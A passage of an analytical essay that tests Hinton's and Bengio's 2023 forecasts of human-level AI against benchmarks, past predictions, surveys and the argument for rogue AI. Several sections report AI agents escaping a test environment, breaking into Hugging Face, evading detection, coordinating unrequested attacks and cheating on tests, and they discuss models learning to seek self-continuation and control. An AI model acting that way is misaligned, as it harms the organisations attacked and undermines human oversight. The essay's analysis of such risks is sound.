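A more serious caveat is that mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and prove things that have no single numerical answer. In October 2026, OpenAI provided some evidence on proofs in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can verify, though OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Hinton's claim on *Firing Line* that AI was already smarter than almost all mathematicians now seems fair when limited to solving stated problems.

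ARC-AGI-3 is a test designed to be harder for AI than for people. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The score also depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so solving a game through long trial and error scores low. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

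On the same day, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software around a model that passes it information and manages its memory. The lower score, 62.7%, came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. The higher score came from a harness that uses memory-management features OpenAI designed. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare models. The higher score is also informative about what AI can do, since customers use a model together with its software. But it makes the model's own intelligence harder to judge, because more than a third of the score depended on the harness.

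### Research, where people still do the judging

Hinton told *Firing Line* that AI now writes almost all the code at Anthropic and has made research there much faster. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. No outsider has checked that figure, and the amount of code is a poor measure of research because a program can be much longer than it needs to be and someone still has to decide what it is for.

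According to 虎嗅网, Hinton discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, and within minutes the system had designed an experiment, run the code and reported the results. The same work would once have taken a week. But Hinton chose the idea, and he needed decades of experience to judge what the results meant.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found much the same division in an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The test covered only two papers, and stronger models have come out since.

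OpenAI's figures cover more work than METR's. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", but people had to step in during more than half of the *successful* agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. METR's tasks are probably much tidier than a researcher's working day, which would help explain how it could find a time horizon of 16 hours.

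### What the results mean for the expectations of 2023

In 2023, Hinton advised projecting the previous five years of progress forwards. Progress on tests of software and mathematics has since matched that projection and, if anything, exceeded it. The puzzle about fading paint that GPT-4 impressed him by solving is trivial compared with a problem that takes a professional mathematician weeks.

Bengio was also right that the gap in deliberate reasoning was smaller than he had believed before ChatGPT, though his explanation has proved less accurate. He suspected that scale alone was supplying what LLMs lacked, but much of the later gain came from training them with reinforcement learning to reason step by step. This was a new method applied to the same kind of network, so it fits neither the view that scale is enough nor the view in his earlier papers that LLMs lacked essential ingredients.

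LeCun's argument from accumulating errors has held up badly. Models complete tasks that take people many hours and require thousands of steps. By his formula, they should almost never succeed. He could reply that these systems are no longer pure LLMs, because they also rely on reinforcement learning, tools and elaborate harnesses. They do, but his claim becomes impossible to test if a system stops counting as an LLM whenever an addition makes it succeed. Current benchmarks barely test his argument about the physical world. METR's tasks, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 all take place inside a computer, so even perfect scores would be very little evidence of whether a system trained mainly on text can run a kitchen.

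In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. As Hinton noted on *Firing Line*, they shared knowledge largely by writing to each other, mostly in English, which is how people do it. The attack therefore doesn't confirm his claim about digital minds pooling their knowledge, because the advantage he had in mind was averaging weights.

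Christiano used the same attack as evidence in Toronto. The attack is good evidence that AI agents will get around restrictions to reach a goal, and therefore that people may lose control of them. It is much weaker evidence about when AI will match people at most cognitive tasks, since a system that is excellent at getting around restrictions can still be mediocre at science.

The 2023 date ranges remain almost entirely untested. Hinton's begins in May 2028 and Bengio's in August 2028, so both predicted that human-level AI would not exist in November 2026. Bengio's range would first prove wrong if human-level AI arrived before it begins, which he gave a chance of at most 10%. If Hassabis's date is right, human-level AI will arrive close to the start of that range, and if the company insiders who worry Hinton are right, it could arrive earlier.

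## How much weight the pioneers' estimates carry

People outside the field have to decide how far to trust Hinton and Bengio until results can settle the matter. Romero (2023), in *The Missing Piece in Geoffrey Hinton's Newfound Fear of AI Existential Risk*, complained that people discussing Hinton's departure from Google considered how afraid he was and how many experts agreed, but not how confident he was. In Romero's reading, Hinton was worried because he didn't know what would happen.

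Hinton and Bengio know better than almost anyone how neural networks learn and what the networks of 2023 still did badly. But the date when human-level AI arrives also depends on matters outside their expertise, such as how much companies will spend. Weather forecasters can improve with practice because they find out the next day whether it rained. Nobody can improve at predicting human-level AI this way, because it may take decades to find out whether a forecast was right.

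### Founders who were wrong before

Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky once had the standing that Hinton and Bengio have now. Both helped found AI research in the 1950s and won the Turing Award. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. No such machines existed by the end of those periods, in 1985 and 1978.

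Simon was better at predicting what computers would do than when they would do it. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov until nearly forty years later.

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of these 95 to a single year and compared it with the year in which the forecaster was writing. More than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, whatever decade they were writing in. Experts and amateurs gave much the same answers, and the predictions that had already failed looked just like those whose dates were still to come.

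The estimate of 5 to 20 years fits this pattern uncomfortably well. Twenty years is soon enough to interest people, but few will check after that long whether the prediction was right.

However, the collection isn't a fair sample of what researchers believed. People are more likely to publish startling dates, and journalists are more likely to quote them. When the research group AI Impacts reanalysed the collection in 2015, it found that people working on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, perhaps because people who expect success soon choose that work. Past failures also don't show that the next forecast will fail, because if human-level AI ever arrives, someone will have predicted it correctly after many others had got it wrong.

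Armstrong and Sotala's result does show that in the past an expert's date alone was little more reliable than an amateur's. A prediction's credibility therefore depends mostly on the reasons behind it, and Bengio had better reasons than Simon. In 2023 Bengio could point to a program that wrote passable essays on almost any subject, whereas the programs Simon could point to in 1965 proved simple theorems.

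### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton has also made a forecast whose date has passed. In 2016 he advised against training more radiologists because he expected AI to read images better than they could within five years. OncoDaily's *Jensen Huang Delivers a Powerful, Hopeful Answer to Gloomy AI Job Forecasts* reports that Huang recalled this advice on Joe Rogan's podcast. Hinton also said at the time that it might take ten years, and that period ended in autumn 2026.

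Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. AI is now used in nearly every area of radiology, but there is still a shortage of radiologists, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year. Specialist training takes about five years, so if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, almost no new radiologists would have qualified since about 2021.

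His claim about what AI would be able to do has held up better. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) compared AI-supported breast screening with the usual system, in which two radiologists read every scan. AI-supported screening detected at least as many cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%. But the trial tested AI on a narrow question about one type of scan, and radiologists still made the final decisions.

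Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent little more than a third of their time on it and the rest on tasks like supervising examinations and talking to patients and other doctors. According to AllMind AI's *Jensen Huang says an incorrect nine-year-old prediction about AI*, Huang says hospitals keep hiring because AI lets them examine more patients and earn more. The Decoder notes that Hinton has since admitted he put too much weight on image analysis.

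The number of radiologists matters little to Hinton's dates for human-level AI, because those dates are about what AI can do, not whom hospitals employ. The reason for his mistake matters more. He saw networks improve quickly at reading scans, the most visible part of a radiologist's job, and underestimated the rest. In 2023 he and Bengio were impressed above all by how well chatbots used language, but language may likewise be only the most visible part of human intelligence.

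### Huang's attack and Hinton's answer

Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, used the radiology forecast against Hinton in September 2026 on the New York Times podcast *The Ezra Klein Show*. When Klein asked about Hinton's estimate that AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying society, Huang said the figure was "not grounded on science" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). He called it irresponsible and cited the advice about radiologists as a prediction that had proved wrong (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). He added, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

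"All" is an exaggeration. Hinton spent decades predicting that computers would do remarkable things if they learned as brains do, while colleagues mocked the idea. As late as 2009, according to the Bengali-language newspaper Ajker Patrika, a reviewer told Bengio that his paper did not belong at a machine-learning conference because it was about neural networks. Nvidia has since become one of the world's most valuable companies by selling the chips that train those networks. Like Simon, Hinton has been better at judging what will work than how soon it will happen.

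Huang was right that the 10% isn't a scientific result, and Hinton doesn't claim it is. According to Scribner, Hinton had told CNN in August that such estimates amount to a "wild guess". NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* covers an interview in which he called his own figure of 10 to 20% more of a "gut feeling". The figure is a probability of disaster, so it could be far too high even if human-level AI arrived exactly when he expects.

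Hinton answered in the Guardian on 13 October that he wasn't predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus after hearing it had a 10% chance of crashing. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes him as saying that he gives numbers to convey that the risk is serious.

The comparison works without an accurate figure, since few people would board at a 2% risk either. But the risk must be well above that of an ordinary bus, which people accept every day. A wild guess could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so Hinton still has to argue that the danger isn't negligible. If AI would have cured diseases, refusing it also does more harm than waiting for the next bus.

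Days before the Klein interview came out, Huang made his own prediction, telling CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of 2030 being the end of the world, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Doomsday By 2030?*. Hinton replied on CNN that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). That objection applies to Hinton's own 10% too, but it counts more against Huang's 0%, because ruling something out completely takes more evidence than calling it possible. The two figures cover different periods, so someone could give 0.1% for the years to 2030 and 10% for the coming decades without contradiction.

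### Experts who expected too little

Adding a few decades to experts' dates would not reliably correct them, because many experts have recently expected progress to come later than it did. In a 2022 tournament run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on shorter-term questions, estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Olympiad is a competition for the best school students. The median expert gave 8.6% and the median superforecaster 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

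In 2026 the institute wrote that recent results on AI tests suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. This makes the failures of the 1960s and 1970s a poor reason to assume that Hinton and Bengio's estimates are too early. It doesn't show that human-level AI is near, because competition problems are far more clearly defined than most of what people do.

### What other researchers and forecasters expect

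The survey by Grace and colleagues is one of a series from AI Impacts. In 2016 the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by about 2061 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date had barely changed by the summer of 2022, when it was 2060, but it moved to 2047 by October 2023 and to 2042 by December 2024.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey. The field shortened its estimates at about the same time as Hinton and Bengio, though by less. The expected wait in the survey fell by roughly a third, from 38 years to 24, while Hinton, who had expected 30 to 50 years or longer, changed his estimate to 5 to 20. Some of the change in the survey may come from who answered, because AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six venues in 2023.

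Bengio was also far more confident than the researchers surveyed in 2023. They put the chance of human-level AI by 2047 at 50%, while he gave at least 90% by 2043. His lower threshold of "most cognitive tasks" explains part of that difference but probably not all of it.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the later dates that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave in spring 2026. The panel used a demanding definition of AGI, under which a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

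It would be a mistake to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. Combining the two medians gives a rough overall figure:

chance of AGI by 2050 = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The date at which the overall chance reaches 50% must therefore be later than 2050.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, expect AI much sooner. In July 2026 their combined forecast for a "weakly general" AI was August 2028. To count, a single system has to pass a Turing test, do well in a school mathematics exam and play an old video game, among other things. The forecast for the first "general" AI, which also has to assemble a model car from instructions, was October 2032. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so people who follow AI closely are probably overrepresented.

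| Who | When | What the date is for | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Summer 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | The same | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | Beating top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
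| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First "general" AI | 2032 |

The wording of a question can matter as much as the definition. Someone with a settled opinion would give matching answers whether a survey asked for a year or a probability, but few people have one, so they make up an answer on the spot, using the question as a starting point. A person may readily give 2045 as the year by which the chance reaches 50%, yet feel that 20% is already a lot when asked about the chance within 20 years.

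In the 2023 round, the two forms of the question gave dates 17 years apart, so 2047 is only a rough estimate. The combined date had moved by less than that, 13 years, from 2060 in the 2022 round. This shift is still more informative than either date, because AI Impacts used both forms each time and the wording affected both rounds.

### Opinions that aren't separate

Hinton and Bengio reached the same conclusion, but not fully independently. Bengio thanked Hinton for commenting on a draft of *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, and in August 2023 he cited Hinton's Cambridge talk. Ajker Patrika describes them as close friends who belonged to the small Canadian group that kept neural-network research going when it was unfashionable. They also judged the same few chatbots. Freedom Bunker reported that Hinton's alarm in November 2026 came partly from Christiano's lectures, so Christiano's view isn't fully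 independent of Hinton's either.

Averaging several estimates makes them more accurate because their errors partly cancel out. Errors that people share don't cancel. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if everyone is always wrong in the same way. If all *n* people are about equally reliable, then:

equivalent number of independent opinions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

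Nobody has measured ρ for Hinton and Bengio. If it were 0.8, their two opinions would count as 2 / 1.8, or about 1.1, independent ones. Adding Christiano with the same correlation would raise this only to 1.15. Correlation also reduces the weight of large surveys, since AI researchers read the same papers and news. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey would count as about ten independent ones.

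Shared errors are a real danger in this field. Simon and Minsky both attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, and both were too optimistic.

Even if Bengio learned the argument about digital copies from Hinton, his agreement is some evidence that it is sound, provided he checked it and found no mistake. His agreement is much weaker evidence about dates, because both men could be overlooking the same obstacle. LeCun, who shared their prize and saw the same chatbots, thinks they are overlooking one.

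### Speaking against their own work

People usually give more credit to a witness who testifies against his own interest. Hinton told the New York Times in 2023 that he regretted his life's work, and consoled himself with the excuse that "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (quoted in Fortune). In 2026 he said that humanity might have been better off if nobody had developed AI, and that he had to risk his whole reputation on the warning, according to iefimerida's *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»*.

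Bengio was more measured. The BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He denied having said this, but described how painful it was to think that he might have contributed to something greatly destructive. He argued that people in this position tend to brush such thoughts aside or look for reassurance. If he is right, AI researchers are more likely to underestimate the danger than to overestimate it, and those who warn about it have overcome a bias.

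This is a good reason to think both men are sincere, but a weaker reason to believe their dates. Admitting that your invention is dangerous is unpleasant, but saying that it will soon surpass the human mind also emphasizes its importance. Hinton's regret in the New York Times interview was about people misusing AI, which they could do long before it reaches human level. And someone who gave up a lot when he changed his mind may find it hard to change it back.

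In the post where he gave his estimate with "90% confidence", Bengio acknowledged that biases were probably still affecting his thinking, and he warned people on both sides, himself included, against overconfident statements.

People tend to misjudge that sort of confidence. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions. About 43% of the answers fell outside the ranges, when only 2% should have. Bengio knows far more about AI than those students knew about their questions, but he was predicting the future, which is harder than recalling a fact.

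### What "5 to 20 years" commits Bengio to

We have to turn Bengio's estimate into a curve to see what would count against it. He didn't say how the remaining 10% divides, so we assume that 5% falls before August 2028 and 5% after August 2043. We also assume that the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This is a common choice for waiting times because they can't be negative but can be very long.

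On a bell curve, 5% lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the middle and 5% lies equally far above it. The middle of the logarithms corresponds to the geometric mean of 5 and 20, so:

median wait = √(5 × 20) = 10 years, or August 2033

standard deviation of the logarithm = ln(20/10) / 1.645 = 0.42

December 2026 is 3⅓ years after the post, about 2.6 standard deviations below the middle (ln(3.33/10) / 0.42 ≈ −2.6). Only about 0.5% of a bell curve lies further down, so Bengio's estimate implies a chance of under 1% that human-level AI would exist by then.

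A sceptic who is certain that human-level AI won't arrive before the middle of the century gives a 100% chance that it will still be absent in December 2026. Bengio gives 99.5%. If it is still absent then, Bayes's rule shifts the odds towards the sceptic by a factor of 1 / 0.995, or about 1.005, which is practically nothing. The table continues the calculation.

| If there is still no human-level AI in | Chance of arrival by then on Bengio's estimate | Factor by which the odds shift towards the sceptic |
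|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| August 2028 | 5% | 1.05 |
| August 2030 | 20% | 1.25 |
| August 2033 | 50% | 2 |
| August 2038 | 83% | 6 |
| August 2043 | 95% | 20 |

The early rows don't depend much on the choice of curve. Even if the whole 10% lay before August 2028, spread evenly over the five years, the chance of arrival by December 2026 would be only about 7%, and the factor would be 1.07.

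The absence of human-level AI in 2026 neither shows that Bengio's estimate was wrong nor counts as a success for it. Even if human-level AI still hasn't arrived by 2033, an open-minded reader should only double the odds that the sceptic is right. Hinton's version of the range is even harder to refute, because he gave it "without much confidence" and never said how likely he thought it was to be wrong.

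The calculation also assumes that people will recognise human-level AI. Metaculus has a list of tests and the Forecasting Research Institute will ask its panel, but Bengio did not say how to decide what counts as "most cognitive tasks". More than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll already say that AGI exists, so people could still be arguing in 2033 about whether his median date was too early or too late.

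## What the case for rogue AI needs from the premise

Most of Bengio's case for taking rogue AI seriously does not depend on settling whether human-level AI has arrived. None of its steps includes a date, and an AI system might become dangerous well before it matches people at most cognitive tasks.

### Where Hypothesis 1 enters the argument

Bengio needs Hypothesis 1 to argue that people could build a goal-directed superintelligence (Claim 1) and a potentially rogue AI (Claim 3). Without it he has no argument for either claim, although both might still be true for other reasons.

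He concludes only that somebody could build a potentially rogue AI if human-level intelligence is possible in machines, if digital advantages take it further, and if researchers find the principles. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes a 1951 passage in which Alan Turing reasoned in much the same way. Turing assumed "for the sake of argument" that thinking machines were a genuine possibility, and concluded that people should expect them to take control "at some stage", without saying when.

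Bengio twice writes as if he had shown more than this. First, he loosely restates Hypothesis 1 as the claim that "we understand principles" behind human-level learning. If that were true, the condition in Claim 3 would be nearly met, and somebody could perhaps build a potentially rogue AI almost immediately. But in his own summary, he credits researchers only with principles behind "several aspects" of human intelligence.

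Later, he writes that learning the recipe for a rogue AI is "only a matter of time, according to Claim 3". Claim 3 does not imply this, because people might never find the principles or might agree to stop looking.

Both passages would work if they added the premise that research will continue and that the principles are simple enough to find. Many readers would accept this premise, but the evidence for it comes from the progress of AI research. The fact that brains are machines adds little support.

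### The weakest premise that would do

Even a proof that no machine can fully match a person would be little comfort if a lesser machine could still do enough damage. Bengio writes in his June 2023 FAQ that an AI need not be "supremely intelligent or completely general" to become a major threat. The skills that worry him include strategy, persuasion, hacking and developing new technology. An AI that had mastered language but not robotics could manipulate or pay people to act for it. Criminals might do a well-paid job without learning that their customer was an AI.

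The case for rogue AI can therefore start from a weaker premise than Hypothesis 1:

*People can build an AI system with enough dangerous skills that, if it acted against them, they could not reliably stop it.*

The case for rogue AI requires that no barrier stops progress in AI before it reaches the level of ability at which losing control becomes dangerous. There may be a barrier above that level, but it would come too late to prevent the danger.

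Most of the objections to the brain-as-machine premise don't affect this weaker one. A computer might break into a power grid even if it can't prove its own Gödel sentence, isn't conscious, and was built without a model of anyone's brain. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, Bengio explicitly drops consciousness from the argument. He says an AI system "seeks" something only in the sense that a plant seeks sunlight, and that his claims are about what such systems observably do and how developers trained them.

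Brains still provide some support for the weaker premise. Human beings are physical systems that have wiped out other species and transformed much of the planet, so physics allows that degree of power. Critch and Krueger ask why people, as products of evolution, should have reached the limit of what any system can do to its environment. It would be a strange coincidence if they had. But this argument only makes the weaker premise plausible, since dangerous systems might be physically possible and still too hard for people to design.

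Critch and Krueger call an AI system "prepotent" if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of people could stop it. Several abilities they suggest might make a system prepotent, and none requires it to match people at everything. It might do science and engineering better than all the world's experts together, talk nations into handing over their resources, or copy itself faster than people can respond. A virus can kill a far more intelligent animal by getting past its immune system and multiplying.

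Bengio also uses the example of a virus, which shows that something can be deadly without being intelligent. But the example helps his case less than it seems to. Humanity has survived every epidemic so far, partly because people can study a virus that can't study them. The usual reason for worrying about AI in particular is that an intelligent opponent would anticipate countermeasures, and this reason is weaker for less intelligent systems.

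The same trade-off applies to any attempt to weaken the premise. If the premise requires less than superintelligence, it is easier to believe that people can build such a system but harder to believe that they couldn't stop it.

Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is about systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking or political strategy. They make plans to achieve objectives. And they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, planned very well, but it modeled only the game, so it couldn't consider what would happen if someone switched it off.

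Carlsmith deliberately set this standard below human-level AI and admitted that some systems meeting it might not be very threatening. He had never found a level of capability both necessary and sufficient for the danger, and doubted that one exists. If he is right, nobody can say exactly how low a limit on AI capability would have to be to keep people safe.

Uneven abilities make the search for a single level even less promising. Researchers call an AI system's capabilities jagged when it is far above people at some tasks and far below them at others. At a summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, Bengio said that such capabilities now made it "meaningless" to think of AGI as reaching human levels. According to Das, in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills*, Bengio expected systems that would be "extremely stupid and weak in some ways" and dangerous in the wrong hands,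 and he thought some might already have dangerous capabilities. The International AI Safety Report, which he was presenting, describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

If Bengio is right, there is reason to worry about AI before it matches people at everything. But "in the wrong hands" refers to people misusing AI, which can happen without loss of control over the system itself. Jaggedness might even make a rogue system easier to stop, because an AI that hacks brilliantly but misjudges how people will react could give itself away early. LeCun's complaint that AI copes badly with the physical world also matters, since a system that can't keep a power station running depends on people who can. That dependence is a partial protection, because it would deter an AI only if the AI cared about staying in operation and planned far enough ahead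 to see the problem. The AI in Bengio's climate example might do neither.

### What the agent incidents of 2026 add

By the summer of 2026, AI agents had escaped from test environments, tried to avoid detection and worked together on attacks nobody had asked for. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called the incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI.

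The incidents support the weaker premise better than any argument about brains does. The systems involved were much better at some tasks than others, and few people would say they matched humans at most cognitive tasks, yet they got past safeguards that experts had designed. So at least a temporary loss of control is possible with AI below the human level.

Bengio attributes the misbehaviour to how developers train these models. The models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing their own goals. Then developers reward them for solving problems, completing tasks and pleasing human raters. The reward adjusts the network only during training, but afterwards the model keeps acting as if rewards were still coming. Bengio concludes that a larger model with longer training will be better at searching for ways to achieve its goals. He also expects it to find that staying in operation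 and gaining control help with almost any goal. If he is right, the misbehaviour could get worse as models become more capable, unless developers change the training.

Bengio presents this as a set of hypotheses. The incidents are strong evidence that agents cheat, but much weaker evidence that they seek power over people. An agent that has learned to exploit weak tests might do so whenever it meets one, without seeking power in other situations. Bengio can reply that cheating and power-seeking have a common cause, since both help a system get what its training rewarded. That is plausible, but counting cases of cheating can't confirm it.

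The incidents also ended with people back in control. A system that breaks into a company until someone notices falls far short of one that all of humanity can't stop. Bengio has been fairly careful to distinguish the two. In The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, he described the destruction of humanity as "an extreme" and added that even a shutdown of a banking system would be very serious. In November he told CBS News that the danger was "not yet in front of us". He also said that the Hugging Face attack, and before it the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, had made him think things could go wrong sooner. He didn't give a new date for human-level AI.

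### What feasibility leaves open

The case for rogue AI needs separate evidence that people will build a dangerous AI system, that it will have harmful goals, and that it will defeat attempts to stop it. Even complete certainty that people can build such a system would not establish any of these claims. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also separates the claim that "some AI systems will have misaligned goals" from the claim that "some of those will seek power."

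On whether someone will build it, Bengio partly relies on large numbers. If a rogue AI is cheap enough for anyone to make, only one person in the world has to want to. As an illustration, let *p* be the chance that any given person with access would do it and *n* the number of people with access:

chance that at least one does = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a million and a million people have access, the chance that someone builds a rogue AI on purpose is 63%. If only a thousand have access, it is 0.1%. In the FAQ, Bengio similarly writes that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall risk by almost as much. This chance thus depends heavily on law, security and price, and not on the nature of the brain.

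Developers might also create a rogue AI by accident. In 2021 Carlsmith expected systems that plan and understand power to be very useful, though he thought companies might have little reason to build them, since tasks such as translation don't seem to need planning or an understanding of power. By 2026 the leading companies were training models to act in the outside world.

Whether the goals will be harmful is harder to judge. Bengio compares AI to a corporation legally required to maximise profit, which may exploit loopholes or lobby to change the law. A small mismatch between the corporation's goals and everyone else's does more harm as the corporation becomes more powerful. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Bengio had become more hopeful about solving the problem, having felt "desperate" three years earlier because he had no idea how to fix it. Meanwhile he made no "U-turn about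 the nature of intelligence", as he told CBS News. His estimate of the risk can evidently change a lot without any change in his view of Hypothesis 1.

A technical fix wouldn't remove the danger completely. Bengio thinks researchers could build a safe "oracle", an AI that answers questions and has no goals. But somebody could write a simple program that repeatedly queries the oracle for the next step and carries out the answers. In 2023 a program called Auto-GPT did this with ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was too weak for the combination to be dangerous.

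One reader discussing Bengio's post online thought it omitted the most important step. By the time anyone can build a superhuman rogue AI, other people will probably have superhuman or nearly superhuman AI too. The rogue system would have to defeat those defenders, not the relatively helpless humanity of 2023. To complete the argument, Bengio would have to show either that alignment is so difficult that the defenders have no powerful AI they can trust, or that attack is much easier than defence.

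Bengio added a step of this kind a month later. In the FAQ he asks experts to estimate four probabilities, all on the assumption that regulation stays as it is:

- P_A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford.
- P_B: if so, someone will intentionally give it a catastrophic goal.
- P_C: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
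- P_D: if any of this goes wrong, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

He combines them as follows:

risk = P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D)

The bracketed term is the probability that at least one of the two things goes wrong. With invented values of 0.5 for P_A, 0.3 for P_B, 0.4 for P_C and 0.7 for P_D, that term is 0.58 and the risk is 0.5 × 0.58 × (1 − 0.7), or 8.7%. Without any defences the risk would be 29%, so the step the post left out reduces the risk more than threefold in this example. The poll has no question about brains, so any contribution from Hypothesis 1 is already included in P_A, along with the ten-year deadline and the price.

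Bengio's best reason to expect defence against rogue AI to fail is that someone will always be the first to make a breakthrough. He worries most about a developer who discovers a better algorithm, runs it with the enormous computing power that already exists, and suddenly has a system far ahead of all others. The defenders would then have AI that is a generation behind. They would also be slowed down by having to make their own systems safe before relying on them, while somebody building a rogue AI could skip that work.

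This reply depends on AI improving in a sudden jump. If AI improves gradually, the defenders get each improvement at about the same time as everyone else, and there are far more of them. The evidence from computer security is mixed. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said that LLMs' ability to help hackers had grown much faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. But according to Das, the safety report Bengio was presenting in February left open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. The critic was therefore right that the original argument had a gap. Bengio has shown how a rogue AI might still succeed, but how likely this is depends on how fast AI improves and how well people prepare.

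### Feasibility and timing in numbers

A simple product shows how much of the risk depends on feasibility and how much on timing:

chance of catastrophe by a given date = chance that dangerous AI is feasible × chance that someone builds it by then, if it is feasible × chance that it causes a catastrophe, if someone builds it

The last factor covers both harmful goals and the failure of defences. All the figures in the table are invented.

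| | Feasible | Built by the date | Causes a catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9% |
| Feasibility becomes certain | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Timeline shortens | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6.3% |

Someone who already thinks dangerous AI is 90% likely to be feasible would learn almost nothing important from a proof that it is. If they instead shortened their timeline as Hinton and Bengio did, their estimate of the risk would rise sevenfold.

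A committed sceptic, by contrast, might give feasibility only a 10% chance but think that a feasible system would probably come soon. The overall risk would then be 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.7%, and the same proof would raise it tenfold, to 7%. The brain-as-machine premise therefore matters most to people who doubt it, and they include few AI researchers.

In 2021, for example, Carlsmith put the chance that dangerous systems would become possible and affordable by 2070 at about 65%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe by then at about 5%. If he had become certain of the first and changed nothing else, his estimate for catastrophe would have risen to 5 / 0.65, or 7.7%. A year later he put it above 10%. Greater confidence that such systems would be possible and affordable can't explain the whole increase, so he must also have become more pessimistic about something else, such as alignment.

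The product treats the factors as separate, but an early date also leaves less time to solve alignment and prepare defences. If shortening the timeline in the table also raised the chance of catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.2, the overall risk would be 12.6%. A later date doesn't remove the risk, because if dangerous AI is feasible and people keep working on it, the middle factor keeps rising as the deadline moves later. Carlsmith chose 2070 mainly because many of his readers could expect to live that long, and he notes that his main arguments don't require AI to arrive in any particular period.

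### Precaution without reliable dates

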